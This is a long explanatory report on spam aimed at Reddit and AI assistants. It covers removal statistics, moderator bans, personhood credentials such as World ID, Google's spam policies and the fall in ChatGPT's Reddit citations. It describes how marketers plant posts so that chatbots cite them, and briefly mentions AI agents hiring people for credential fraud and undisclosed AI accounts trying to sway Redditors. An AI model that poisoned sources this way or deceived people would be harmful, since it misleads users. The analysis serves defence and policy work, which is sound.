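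Reddit also reported that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, and The Star both compare this with the same quarter a year earlier. Chen (2026), in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, compares it with the previous three months. The annual comparison is more likely because two accounts support it. The difference matters because a 20% fall every quarter would add up to 59% in a year.

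Reddit said in April that it was removing 100,000 automated accounts a day, four times the number of spam posts and comments it later reported catching. The figures come from different announcements, but they are consistent with a system that stops many accounts before they post.

Removing accounts early can make spam much more expensive. If accounts cost 8 cents each, and Reddit removed 99 of every 100 new ones before they posted and the last one posted only once, that post would cost the spammer $8, compared with about 10 cents in the earlier example. The spammer would then do better with aged accounts, which passed the registration checks years ago.

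### What removal counts leave out

Reddit's count of 25,000 spam posts caught a day doesn't show what share of spam it catches, because the total could be 30,000 or 250,000. It also doesn't show how many legitimate posts the system removed by mistake.

The totals also don't show whether spam is growing. Reddit attributes the growth in detected spam to better tools rather than a meaningful increase in spam, but Hutchinson treats the 23 million views as evidence of a significant increase in inauthentic activity.

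The meaning of the 20% fall in exposure depends on how Reddit measured the spam it never caught. For example, views of spam that Reddit eventually removed might have fallen 20%, from 10 million a day last year to 8 million this year. If daily views of undetected spam rose from 5 million to 9 million over the same period, users' total exposure would have risen from 15 million to 17 million. Reddit could rule this out by having people check a random sample of the posts users see and publishing the share that was spam.

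Reddit's copyright figures show that the number of removals can be a poor measure of the underlying problem. Van der Sar, in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*, reports that the company removed 19% more items in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, although it received 4% fewer notices. It banned 79% fewer communities for repeat infringement and did not explain why. Reddit's copyright report also counts successful objections. Users filed 688 counter-notices, 221 were valid, and Reddit restored 599 items. An equivalent count for spam would be very useful because it would give at least a minimum for the number of honest posts removed by mistake.

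Shanzila Ahmed, whose start-up ReachLLM creates Reddit content for brands, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the company's posts within a day, and that Reddit had since removed some of those posts. Ahmed's response is to "keep pushing out good new content at regular intervals".

This can work because spammers have to post more often to stay visible when their posts are removed faster. The average number of live posts equals the number published per day multiplied by the number of days each survives. A client who publishes once a week, with posts that last ten days, has 1.4 live posts on average. If Reddit cut survival to one day, the client would have to publish daily to keep one post up. Daily posts about one brand are easy to write, but they are also much easier to notice. The speed of removal therefore matters as much as the number of removals, but daily removal totals don't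 measure speed. Even fast removal isn't a complete remedy, because assistants kept citing OtterlyAI's banned subreddits for about seven weeks.

### The moderators' share

Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of post and comment removals on Reddit between July and December 2025. That share covers every kind of rule-breaking, including insults and off-topic posts, so it doesn't show who removes most of the spam.

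Moderators know what a normal conversation in their community looks like, which helps them notice a recommendation that nobody asked for. But they have much less data than Reddit does. They can't see an account's browser or internet provider, and until recently they relied heavily on reading its earlier posts. Reddit now lets users hide their posting history, and PPC Land reported in August 2025 that moderators had seen bot farms take advantage of this. Reddit's automated systems work regardless of the setting, so the change mainly weakens moderators' checks.

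A spammer can also be a moderator, because anyone can create a subreddit and moderate it. Ahmed told Bloomberg that creating subreddits had helped some customers in niche industries get cited by AI. The moderator of such a subreddit has no motive to remove the planted posts, so the job falls to Reddit's own systems. Ahmed acknowledged that accounts now face a greater risk of suspension.

### r/biohackers

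The moderators of r/biohackers gave up on judging posts one at a time and, at the end of May 2026, announced restrictions on posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026) reports that the moderators had found companies systematically planting posts about these products in the forum.

The cholesterol thread described to 404 Media shows why individual checks were failing. Its author added the link only after people had replied, so a check at the time of posting would have passed it. To catch this trick, a filter would have to recheck posts after every edit.

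OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, attributes the flood of spam partly to AI agents. The moderators complained about companies promoting their products, and companies can do that with agents, paid posters or both. A ban on the topic works equally well whichever they use.

The ban also removes honest members' posts about peptides. If companies had planted 30% of the peptide posts, it would remove seven genuine posts for every three advertisements. That ratio is worse than for most of the text detectors in the earlier forum example, although with a ban nobody is accused of being a bot. Members who came for advice on sleep lose nothing, but someone worried about a side effect of an obscure peptide loses one of the few places to ask about it. They may end up in a forum with less careful moderators,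 or ask an AI assistant whose information about the peptide comes from planted posts.

The ban applies to new posts, so any planted threads that the moderators haven't found can stay online, and assistants can still retrieve them. With no new discussions to compete with, those threads could become more prominent. Deleting all the old threads would remove the planted ones, but it would also remove years of genuine advice.

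### Bans on machine-written text

Other communities restrict AI text instead of a topic. Reddit bans spam sitewide but has no blanket rule against AI content. Tech Brew notes that many subreddits require members to disclose AI content or prohibit it. People in busy threads often accuse each other of using ChatGPT.

These rules are hard to enforce for the same reasons that text detectors are unreliable on short comments. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators about AI-generated content. Moderators know only about the posts that somebody noticed, so when they find fewer, they can't tell whether members are following the rules or hiding their use of AI better.

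Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, within a week of the program's release, mainly because it was being flooded with answers that looked good but were often wrong, whether or not they promoted anything. In June 2023, many of its moderators went on strike after the company restricted their power to remove posts and suspend users for suspected AI writing. The company argued that the moderators' methods led them to accuse too many genuine contributors, while the moderators feared that bad answers would overwhelm the site.

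A ban on AI text makes the same two mistakes against search spam as a text detector: it penalizes honest AI-assisted comments and misses hand-typed advertisements. A rule that members must disclose any commercial connection avoids both mistakes, and moderators can enforce it using evidence such as a history of praising one company's products. Spammers will break that rule too, but honest members can easily follow it.

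## Would proving that a poster is human help?

Checking that posters are human could make spam much more expensive, but only if the check stops one person from running hundreds of accounts. Most checks that websites use today don't, because they only show that somebody solved a puzzle or unlocked a phone, which a paid worker can do all day.

### What each check proves

| Check | What it proves | Can one person pass it for many accounts? | What the site or its contractor learns |
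| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAPTCHA | A person or a program solved a puzzle | Yes | Very little |
| Passkey or face unlock | Somebody is probably present at a device | Yes | Nothing about who it is |
| Phone number or payment | Somebody spent something scarce | Yes, at a price per account | A number or card details |
| World ID | A distinct person enrolled | Only up to the site's limit | A pseudonym |
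| Government ID | A named person exists | Only up to the site's limit | Name, photo and date of birth |

CAPTCHAs are now too cheap to solve to deter spammers. *Broken Gates* (2026) tested seven paid solving services, which beat puzzle CAPTCHAs almost every time. They averaged only a 23% success rate against Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores a visitor's behaviour instead of setting a puzzle. Two of the services also handled a harder type, for $1.80 to $2.99 per thousand. Requiring one of those for every forum post would add about $0.003 to the cost of the ten-cent placement in the earlier example.

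AI models can also solve the puzzles. In *COGNITION* (2025), they solved many types for less than ten cents per success, while six harder types cost ten to a hundred times as much. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap. Websites can't simply keep making puzzles harder, because people have to solve them too.

With a passkey, the user's device creates a pair of matching keys for an account and gives the website only the public one. At login, the website sends a random number. The owner unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device uses it to sign the number. The website can verify the signature but never receives the fingerprint. Passkeys protect well against stolen passwords, but they do little to show how many people are behind a group of accounts, because one phone can hold passkeys for fifty accounts.

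A phone number for use on X can cost as little as 8 cents. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues argue in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware keys are too easy to collect to show that two users are different people. X still required a unique phone number for Community Notes, its system for adding context to posts, to limit sock puppets. Elon Musk also gave bots as one reason for offering paid subscriptions on X. An honest member pays the same fee as a spammer pays for each account, and the fee is hardest on people with little money.

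World ID is the largest system that tries to establish that each user is a different person. Its operators photograph each person's irises with a device called the Orb and check that the person hasn't enrolled before. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) gives World's own count of about 18 million verified people, up from the 6 million sign-ups World announced in July 2024. Reddit has about 121 million daily users, so World ID holders would make up only about 15% of them even if every holder used Reddit every day.

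A government ID check gives the strongest link to a real person, but it collects much more information than a forum needs. It isn't foolproof either. Adler and colleagues point out that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of somebody holding a fake driving licence, and that criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports.

### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real, distinct person, which doesn't reveal who. Adler and colleagues set two requirements for it. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can use the credential to follow its holder from site to site, even if the sites and the issuer share their records. One way to build it has five steps:

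1. **Enrolment.** An issuer, such as a government or a charity, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before.
2. **Keys.** The person's device creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys, and the secret stays on the device.
3. **Proof.** When the person joins a website, the device proves that its secret matches some key on the list without revealing which one. This is a zero-knowledge proof, the method that Digg used.
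4. **Pseudonym.** The device combines the secret with the website's name to produce a pseudonym, which the website stores.
5. **Expiry.** The credential lapses after a while, or the issuer checks again that the right person still holds it.

The fourth step limits the number of accounts. A toy version shows how it can work:

pseudonym = remainder when (site number)^secret is divided by 23

Suppose Ana's secret is 6 and a forum's number is 5. Ana's pseudonym on the forum is 8, the remainder when 5⁶ (15,625) is divided by 23. If Ana tries to open a second account there, her device has to produce 8 again, and the forum can see that it is taken. She can't make up another number, because the zero-knowledge proof also covers this calculation. Ben, whose secret is 9, gets 11 and can join as a different person.

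On a blogging site whose number is 7, Ana's pseudonym is 4. The forum and the blogging site can compare their records, but nothing in them shows that 8 and 4 belong to the same person. If the forum bans 8 for spam, Ana can't return with the same credential, and the forum still doesn't know who she is.

Anyone could break the toy version by trying all 22 possible secrets. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method can recover the secret in a reasonable time.

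This protects only against tracking through the credential. Websites can still recognise Ana by an email address, a network address or unusual browser settings.

Enrolment is the hard part. An issuer can check identity documents, take biometric measurements, or rely on enrolled people to vouch for new ones. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) gives BrightID and Proof of Humanity as examples of vouching. Vouching can show that a person exists, but it is weaker at showing that they haven't enrolled twice, since someone with two separate groups of friends might get a credential through each.

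Lost phones are also a problem, because an issuer that keeps no record of which key belongs to whom can't tell which one to cancel when a user asks for a replacement. If it issues another anyway, the user may end up with two. Keeping a record would solve this but make the issuer's files more sensitive. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry periods as a compromise, so that a person who loses a credential doesn't have to wait long for the old one to expire.

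They also want several issuers, so that someone who distrusts one can choose another. This loosens the limit, because a forum that accepts credentials from three issuers might have to let one person hold three accounts. That is still far fewer than a spammer can get with phone numbers.

The European Union has most of the parts for such a system. By December 2026, every member state must offer residents a digital identity wallet containing identity data that is unique to each person in that state. But Porcelli found that the wallet's current design lets users delete the pseudonym they show to a service and get a new one, so limiting each pseudonym to one account would not stop a person from opening several.

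Porcelli's own proposal avoids showing the wallet to every website. An issuer checks the wallet once and hands out a fixed number of anonymous tokens, and the person's browser uses one per visit. This could keep anonymous crawlers out of a site. It suits forums less well, because a site can't recognise a returning visitor from the tokens and so can't keep out a spammer who still has some left. Porcelli acknowledges that comments and votes need a lasting pseudonym for each site. The wallet changes this requires have been proposed but not implemented.

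### What Reddit asks for

Reddit adopted a much milder check. On 25 March 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced four measures, which PPC Land describes in detail. Reddit would label permitted bots "App", keep removing harmful ones, ask some suspicious accounts to show that a person runs them, and make suspected bots easier to report. The removals, about 100,000 accounts a day, were a long-standing operation.

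Reddit said the human checks would be "rare" and would not apply to most users, according to Biometric Update. An account that fails may face restrictions. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit started with passkeys and Face ID and was considering World ID. Huffman described government ID as the least secure, least private and least preferred option, and said Reddit would use it only where the law requires. Age-verification laws may require it in the UK, Australia and some US states, according to Slashdot.

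Huffman had prepared users for this in 2025, after an outcry over undisclosed AI accounts that had tried to change Redditors' minds on controversial subjects. Social Media Today quotes him saying at the time that Reddit would need to know whether users were human and, in some places, whether they were adults, but never their names. In March, Help Net Security reported a more specific promise that Reddit wouldn't learn a user's real identity from the check, and that the outside company wouldn't learn the user's Reddit name or activity.

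Reddit's policy targets automated accounts and does not cover machine-written text. Huffman said the aim was to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". A marketer who pastes LLM-written praise for a mattress into a thread and then touches a fingerprint reader would pass. Reddit prohibits such covert promotion but has to detect it some other way.

Many users welcomed the labels but objected to the checks. One said they lost an Instagram account that had been wrongly flagged as automated and could not get it back even after sending in videos. Others worried that people would report accounts with unpopular opinions as bots to trigger a check. PPC Land notes that Huffman's post described no safeguards against this.

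Reddit has since announced that it will also check users' ages. Yildirim (2026), in *Reddit Expands Restrictions for Kids and Teens*, reported on 7 December that a model will estimate each user's age, starting with the age of the account and data associated with its email address. Users it mistakes for teenagers will have to verify their age through outside companies. The model isn't meant to stop spam, and it may well classify the old accounts that spammers buy as belonging to adults.

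The age check could still affect spam indirectly. Bell (2026) reported in *Reddit is expanding age verification and working on parental controls* that Reddit expects the check to help it move to a logged-in service. If Reddit required an account even for reading, many more people would have to go through its registration checks, and a burdensome check would drive away more readers.

Other platforms also check a user's age more readily than whether each account belongs to a different person. Open Rights Group reports in *Roblox, Reddit and Discord users compelled to use biometric ID system* that these three platforms use the identity company Persona. A face scan can show that a user looks like an adult, but the same adult could pass the scan for ten accounts unless somebody compares the scans. X also labels "good" bots, according to TechSpot.

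### What a check does to the price of a post

In the earlier example, raising the price of an account from $5 to $50 raised the cost of a post from about $0.10 to $1.00. That increase assumes every account has to pass the expensive check. Reddit checks only suspicious accounts, so a spammer whose account was flagged would abandon it and buy another for $5 rather than spend $45 to keep it.

A selective check therefore affects a spammer much as a ban would, but honest people can pass it. Suppose Reddit flags 1,000 accounts, of which 400 belong to genuine members. A ban would shut out all 400, while a passkey check would take each of them a few seconds. But if a spammer could pay a worker ten cents to unlock a phone, the spam accounts would survive too. A passkey is too easy for spammers to work as a selective check, which needs to be expensive for them and easy for genuine members.

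A limit on accounts per person comes closer to this, because most members need one account and a spammer needs many. The main Bilibili group that Tang and colleagues traced had 850 active accounts in 2025. Under a strict limit, its operators would have had to find 850 people or publish the same articles from fewer accounts. Each remaining account would then have had to promote more clients, making the network easier to detect.

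The limit would probably help most against fake votes. If accounts cost $50 instead of $5, the post with ten fake votes in the earlier example would cost about $11.00 instead of $1.10. A forum could let anyone comment but count only the votes of verified people, so a newcomer could ask about an embarrassing rash without proving they are human. Since Reddit's AI search mostly selects highly rated comments, counting only verified votes could also make the search harder to manipulate.

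### Renting a person

Spammers who can't fake verified people can pay real people for access to their verified accounts. The best evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019 that tried to give each person one account, one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines its first three years.

Idena had strong defences against people holding or buying extra accounts. Every one to three weeks, all its members had to log in at the same moment and solve six picture puzzles within two minutes. Because everyone took the test at once, a person could keep at most two or three accounts, by the researchers' rough estimate, and most could keep only one. Idena also locked up a fifth of each account's earnings. Withdrawing that money cancelled the account, and a seller could still do this after the sale, so buyers had good reason not to trust sellers.

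These defences kept bots out and discouraged the sale of accounts, but operators recruited real people to solve the puzzles and hand over control of their accounts, sometimes for a share of the reward. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of all accounts, and three of those operators controlled about 19%. A member could earn only $2 to $14 for half an hour's work every few weeks. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman holds its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

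Forums don't normally pay people to enrol, so fewer would join just to hand over an account. But a spammer can pay them to do it. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks including credential fraud and getting past login checks, at a median of $25. If $25 bought a verified account that lasted for 50 posts, each post would cost about $0.50. That is five times the cost in the original example, but a planted mattress recommendation could easily be worth it.

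Adler and colleagues reply that people have more to lose by selling a credential if they can get only one. This seems right for the credential as a whole but less so for an account on a single site. Someone who never uses Reddit can verify an account there, hand it to a spammer and lose nothing when Reddit bans it. Each site sees a different pseudonym, which protects Ana from tracking but also keeps other sites from learning of the ban, so the same person can then sell an account on Quora.

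Even so, the supply would be limited. If one in every thousand of World's 18 million verified people were willing to sell a Reddit account, spammers could get 18,000 accounts in total. Reddit removes more than five times that many every day. Bulk spam that depends on a constant supply of new accounts could not continue with so few, but a careful agency that needs thirty accounts for a supplement client would hardly be affected.

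Renting also undermines the link between a verified account and a human author. The holder can let a program post, and neither the credential nor Porcelli's tokens would reveal it. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that the guarantees of systems like World ID hold only to the extent that people can't resell, share or automate the credential. Cryptographers have designed deterrents, such as tokens that reveal their owner after too many uses and tokens whose buyer can steal the seller's secret. Porcelli notes that neither is yet a standard.

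A visible "verified human" badge could even help paid posters, because readers may take it as a sign of honesty. If a post costs $1.00 and half of all posts survive, a surviving post must be worth $2.00 for the poster to break even. A badge that raised its value from $1.50 to $2.50 would turn a loss into a profit. In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) set out to let people prove that they are reputable as well as real and unique. A forum that wants to reduce covert promotion needs evidence of reputation too, and an issuer that has met somebody once can't provide it.

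### Anonymity and exclusion

Many people on forums use a second account to ask about a debt, an illness or a violent partner. A strict limit of one account per person would make them ask under their usual name or not at all. A site can avoid this by allowing, say, three accounts per credential and ensuring that nobody can link them, as Adler and colleagues suggest. But each verified person then becomes worth more to a spammer. If renting a person costs $50 and each account can make 50 posts, a post costs $1.00 with one account per person and $0.33 with three.

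People may also keep quiet because they don't trust the mathematics. Adler and colleagues accept that a credential can discourage free speech if its holders merely believe somebody could identify them. They also warn that readers may dismiss what unverified people write, and that a hostile government could deny its critics credentials. Several Reddit users said they would leave if the company made ID checks compulsory, however carefully it designed them.

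Any compulsory check will shut some people out. Adler and colleagues cite World Bank estimates from 2023 that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity usable for online transactions. The EU wallet leaves out residents of other countries and anyone without a suitable device. Refugees may have trouble getting and keeping a credential.

The usual reply is to make verification optional, which can have an effect only if the platform withholds something from unverified accounts. Otherwise, spammers will just stay unverified. Limiting how many links unverified accounts can post in their first month would harm fewer people than refusing to let them post, but it would miss posts that promote a product by name without linking to it.

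### Iris scans and face scans

People can change a stolen password but not their irises. World mainly addresses this by avoiding keeping pictures of them. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that, as of late 2023, it stored a code derived from the iris and kept the image only if the user agreed. World's developers have also published the Orb's design. Adler and colleagues say this helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because it is hard to verify that a particular device has no hidden way to extract data. World conceded in its white paper that determined attackers would probably fool or compromise some Orbs.

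The rechecks that would make renting harder may require more biometric data. *BioBind* (2026) describes two designs by World for confirming that the right person still holds a credential. One compares faces on the user's phone. The other, still a draft in October 2026, would compare them on a protected cloud server that has access to the raw images. A spammer might find it harder to tamper with the server than with a phone, but users would have to trust the server with images of their faces.

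Regulators in several countries have investigated World, then called Worldcoin, over its data collection, and some restricted or banned it on the grounds that it broke local law. By August 2024, when Adler and colleagues published their paper, some of the restrictions had been lifted and some of the bans overturned. These disputes were about how one company collected data, and a credential based on a passport or tax number wouldn't raise the same questions about iris scans.

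Many privacy and civil-liberties groups object to biometric systems more broadly, especially those without strong checks on abuse. Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, complained in February 2026 that UK users might have to submit face scans to Persona to use ordinary internet services. It also objected to Persona's investors. Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel, led two funding rounds worth $350 million in total.

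Reddit keeps only a user's verification status and date of birth after a Persona check, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passkeys. Persona says it doesn't see which communities the user visits. If both companies keep to this, Persona can't connect a face to a post about depression. The objection to Persona's owners would remain, because it is about who profits from the checks and whom users have to trust.

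### The power of issuers

A few companies already dominate age checks. Porcelli cites a study of US states that require them, in which one provider served more than 60% of the websites that verify visitors. If personhood checks became as concentrated, one company's mistake could lock a person out of most of the web.

Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers, with outside audits and public oversight. They write that they don't endorse World ID or any other system. However, two of the paper's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, which sells models that can write spam. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that developed World ID as a way to tell people from bots. It is therefore reasonable to ask for evidence from researchers without that connection.

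Under Porcelli's proposal, a government could stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking their identity data, but it couldn't see which sites they had visited. Tokens the person already held would work until the end of the current period.

An issuer could also cheat, for instance by selling credentials for people who don't exist. Every site that accepts its credentials would then let those fake people in. A site could stop accepting that issuer's credentials, but this would also lock out the honest people who had enrolled with it.

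## Can search engines, AI assistants and the law remove the reward?

A planted post stops paying if search engines and AI assistants ignore it, or if the penalty for getting caught outweighs the earnings. In the earlier example, where a placement costs 10 cents and half of all posts survive, the spammer loses money once a surviving post is worth less than about 20 cents. This holds whether the post came from a bot, a rented account or a person who wrote it by hand.

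### Discounting links

In 2005 Google introduced the nofollow tag and began discounting links in blog comments that carried it. In 2019 it added separate tags for paid links and links in user posts, and began treating all three tags as hints that it may overrule. Google still lists forum comments with optimised links as link spam. Its example is a comment that thanks others for the information and ends with a signature full of search phrases about pizza in San Diego.

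Search engines took away much of the reward for older comment spam by discounting its links. That does almost nothing about a comment that recommends a face spray by name without linking to it, because an AI assistant can still pick up the name and a reader can still search for it.

### Google's content rules

Google (2024) announced new spam policies in March 2024 against expired domain abuse, scaled content abuse and site reputation abuse. Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed website, such as a former medical site, to exploit its old standing in search.

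Google's current examples of scaled content abuse include using AI to generate pages that add nothing for users, and spreading them over several sites to hide the scale. A network that publishes hundreds of similar listicles fits that description well. Google would have to treat a single planted comment as user-generated spam, because it doesn't fit the description.

On 15 May 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. The old wording, which Search Engine Land reproduces, covered only attempts to manipulate Google's systems "into ranking content highly". According to PPC Land, the change added no new rules, and Google said it wanted to make clear that its policies apply to all of Search. The change has no effect on ChatGPT or any other company's assistant.

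Google's usual penalty is to rank a site lower or remove it from results. That works against a spammer's own website but not against a comment on Reddit, because Google is very unlikely to remove Reddit. It could demote the single thread, but that would also demote the honest replies in it. It could also penalise the website of the company that the comment praises, but then a mattress company could get a rival punished by posting obviously fake praise of that rival.

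### Spam updates in 2025 and 2026

Google enforces most of its rules automatically and announces notable changes to its detection as "spam updates", which it lists on a public status page. Rijo (2026) covers the latest one in *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*.

| Spam update | Started | Time to roll out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 26 days, 15 hours |
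| March 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 19 hours, 30 minutes |
| June 2026 | 24 June 2026 | 2 days, 1 hour |
| August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 2 days, 16 hours |
| September 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 13 days, 16 hours |

Google called the September update "a normal spam update" and didn't say which sites it targeted or how many searches it affected. The table shows only that Google is releasing spam updates more often, because a long rollout doesn't mean that Google removed more spam.

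In Search Engine Journal's *Why Google’s Spam Problem Is Getting Worse*, Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs SEO at the Telegraph, says he thinks Google is losing to spam, and he blames cheap AI content and Google's preoccupation with its AI products. One of his examples is a lapsed London road-safety website that was turned into a page of betting sites. He also notes that Google released only four ranking updates of any kind in 2025, down from seven in 2024. The number of updates is a poor measure of enforcement, however, and it has since risen again, with seven core and spam updates completed in 2026 by late November. His examples also don't show how common the spam is.

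### Publishers against the site reputation policy

The site reputation policy is Google's most direct measure against parasite SEO, and it has caused the most trouble. Human reviewers began enforcing it in May 2024, mostly against coupon sections and sponsored articles on well-known sites. In November 2024, Google removed an exception for publishers who supervised the sponsored content. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) also warned that moving a penalised section to another part of the same domain could look like an attempt to evade the rule.

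News publishers make money from such sections. The European Publishers Council argued that the policy hits them disproportionately because they routinely fund editorial pages through advertising and affiliate deals (The Next Web, 2026). In November 2025, the European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which obliges Google to give publishers fair and non-discriminatory access to its search engine. The Commission's monitoring had indicated that Google was demoting news sites that carried content from commercial partners (SCL, *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google*, 2025).

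Google offered to change its spam policy in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026), and announced the changes on 28 August. Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), enforcement depends on where the searcher is. For searchers outside the European Economic Area (EEA), reviewers can still demote the offending section of a site. For those inside it, these penalties stopped applying on 30 August, and Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits.

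Suppose a page about casinos would score 40 points alone, and its newspaper host raises that to 70. Outside the EEA, a reviewer might push it down to 10, which removes the borrowed reputation and adds a penalty. Inside the EEA, the score would fall gradually from 70 towards 40, so the page would lose only the borrowed reputation and may keep the benefit for a while. Google hasn't said how long it takes to separate a page from its host's reputation.

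According to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), a Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that "unfairly penalised publishers" and said the Commission would monitor the new arrangement. Google said it still fears that an overbroad reading of the DMA could stop it from tackling real threats to its results. ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from a Washington think tank, also presents the change as a drawback of the law. Some publishers wanted more, because the change covers only penalties imposed by reviewers, not the ranking algorithms, as The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* points out. PPC Land (2026) notes that Google's announcement doesn't say the inquiry has closed. It also reports the content strategist Lars Lofgren's complaint that Brussels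 was protecting large publishers' spam revenue while ignoring the independent sites that earlier algorithm changes had ruined.

Separation seems the better remedy in principle because it removes exactly the advantage that parasite SEO exploits, and a wrongly separated section can still rank well if it is good. Demotion works faster and deters spammers, which matters if a casino can earn enough in a few weeks to pay for the page.

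None of this applies to a planted forum comment, because Google exempts sites designed for user content. Yet separation would suit those sites, because Google presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain, which is reasonable for a newspaper with editors but much less so for a site where anyone can post. A search engine could instead judge each account or subreddit by its own record, but new members with something useful to say would then be harder to find because they would start with no reputation.

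### What AI assistants can do

Like search engines, AI assistants choose their sources. They can judge the publisher, look for copies of a page, or tell the reader who wrote it. They could also block all user-generated content, but that would exclude genuine advice. Checking that an answer matches its citations doesn't help because, as Tang and colleagues point out, an assistant can report its sources faithfully and still repeat a planted claim.

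Filtering by format would remove too much. In the sample of 1,580 cited pages, 86% of those linked to the network under the broad standard had listicle titles, but so did 49% of the others. An assistant that rejected every listicle would lose about 270 linked pages and about 620 unlinked ones.

Merging near-copies is more promising because it leaves one copy for the assistant to use, but how well it works depends on what the assistant compares. Only 14% of the network's placements had a title nearly identical to one on another account, so matching titles would miss most placements. Comparing whole articles should catch more. In one answer about road bikes, for example, Baidu's Wenxin cited two pages from different websites that shared a 2,630-character passage. But an LLM can reword a passage that long for a fraction of a cent.

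An assistant could also treat pages as one source when they make the same unusual claim. Of the 98 references behind Wenxin's bicycle answers, 51 had the client's name or its "one king and four queens" hierarchy in the title. Merging those 51 would have reduced them from more than half of the sources to 1 of 48. But some of them may be independent articles, and true claims also spread from site to site, so the assistant would have to determine whether the pages came from many people who tried the bicycle or from one agency.

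Account history could help with that, since an article from an account that has promoted 44 unrelated clients deserves less weight than one from a cycling club. Tang and colleagues' rule for spotting network accounts is too error-prone to justify bans. An assistant that gave the flagged accounts less weight would do less harm, because their articles could still appear when nothing better existed.

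Showing readers the publisher would be easier still. They would have more reason for caution if they saw "according to an account with three followers" instead of "according to Bilibili", which suggests a well-known company. But many readers probably wouldn't look at the label, and it would reveal little about a bought account with a long, ordinary history. Tang and colleagues tested none of these measures.

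### Reddit's fall in ChatGPT

Tousseyn of OtterlyAI reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations in the United States fell 89%, from 4.01% to 0.44%, in two steps on 8 and 14 August 2026. The company also found that ChatGPT's total number of citations rose, which would lower Reddit's share even if Reddit citations held steady. But the total would have had to grow about ninefold to explain the whole fall.

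Promptwatch, a second company that tracks citations, found almost the same thing. *ChatGPTのReddit引用が急落 GEO時代もプラットフォーム依存は禁物* (久遠, 2026) reports that, in Promptwatch's data, Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations averaged 0.52% from 14 August, down 86.4% from the previous stable period, which implies a starting share of about 3.8%. Promptwatch also saw Reddit's share fall in Google's AI features, though less sharply. Both companies sell advice or tools to marketers, but they had little to gain from inventing this fall.

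It is unclear why Reddit's ChatGPT citations fell. Tousseyn attributes the fall to the ChatGPT 5.6 update, which arrived at about the same time. Southern (2026), in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*, cautions that the commonly cited explanation doesn't fully establish what happened. OpenAI may have been reacting to spam, but it could also have changed search suppliers, cut costs or given more weight to official sources.

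Other sites also lost citations, which makes a purely anti-spam explanation less likely. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports that citations of some major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings stayed stable. A filter for planted forum comments wouldn't reduce citations of publishers, although the publishers' losses may have had a different cause.

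ChatGPT also still cites Reddit. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a case in which it searched a single subreddit, going back ten years, and took six of its eight citations from there. An old planted thread could still be valuable for a question like that.

Spammers can also move to other platforms. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less*, reports that a study by the SEO company Semrush found ChatGPT citing social media 44% less and Google's AI citing it 52% more. YouTube led in Google's AI Overviews, and TikTok gained on all four AI platforms in the study. After the drop, Tousseyn advised marketers to be active on several platforms.

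Suppose a surviving Reddit post was worth 50 cents, with 30 coming from ChatGPT's users and 20 from everyone else. An 89% fall in exposure in ChatGPT would reduce the 30 cents to about 3 and the total to about 23, still slightly above the break-even point of 20. Only spammers whose break-even point was above 23 cents would give up. Honest members' advice would also lose 89% of its exposure in ChatGPT.

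Manic (2026) predicted in *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm*, published in late June, about six weeks before the fall, that planting posts on Reddit would stop working, as link farms did after Google's Penguin update. The fall fits the prediction only if OpenAI was targeting spam. The comparison with link farms is also not fully reassuring, because He and colleagues found a working link farm with machine-written articles more than a decade after Penguin.

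### If Reddit required a login

*Reddit Is Going Logged-In Only* (Csutoras, 2026) discusses the login requirements Reddit was testing in autumn 2026. If Reddit made them permanent, people who arrived from a search engine would have to sign in to read a thread. Fewer would then see a planted comment, which would lower its value.

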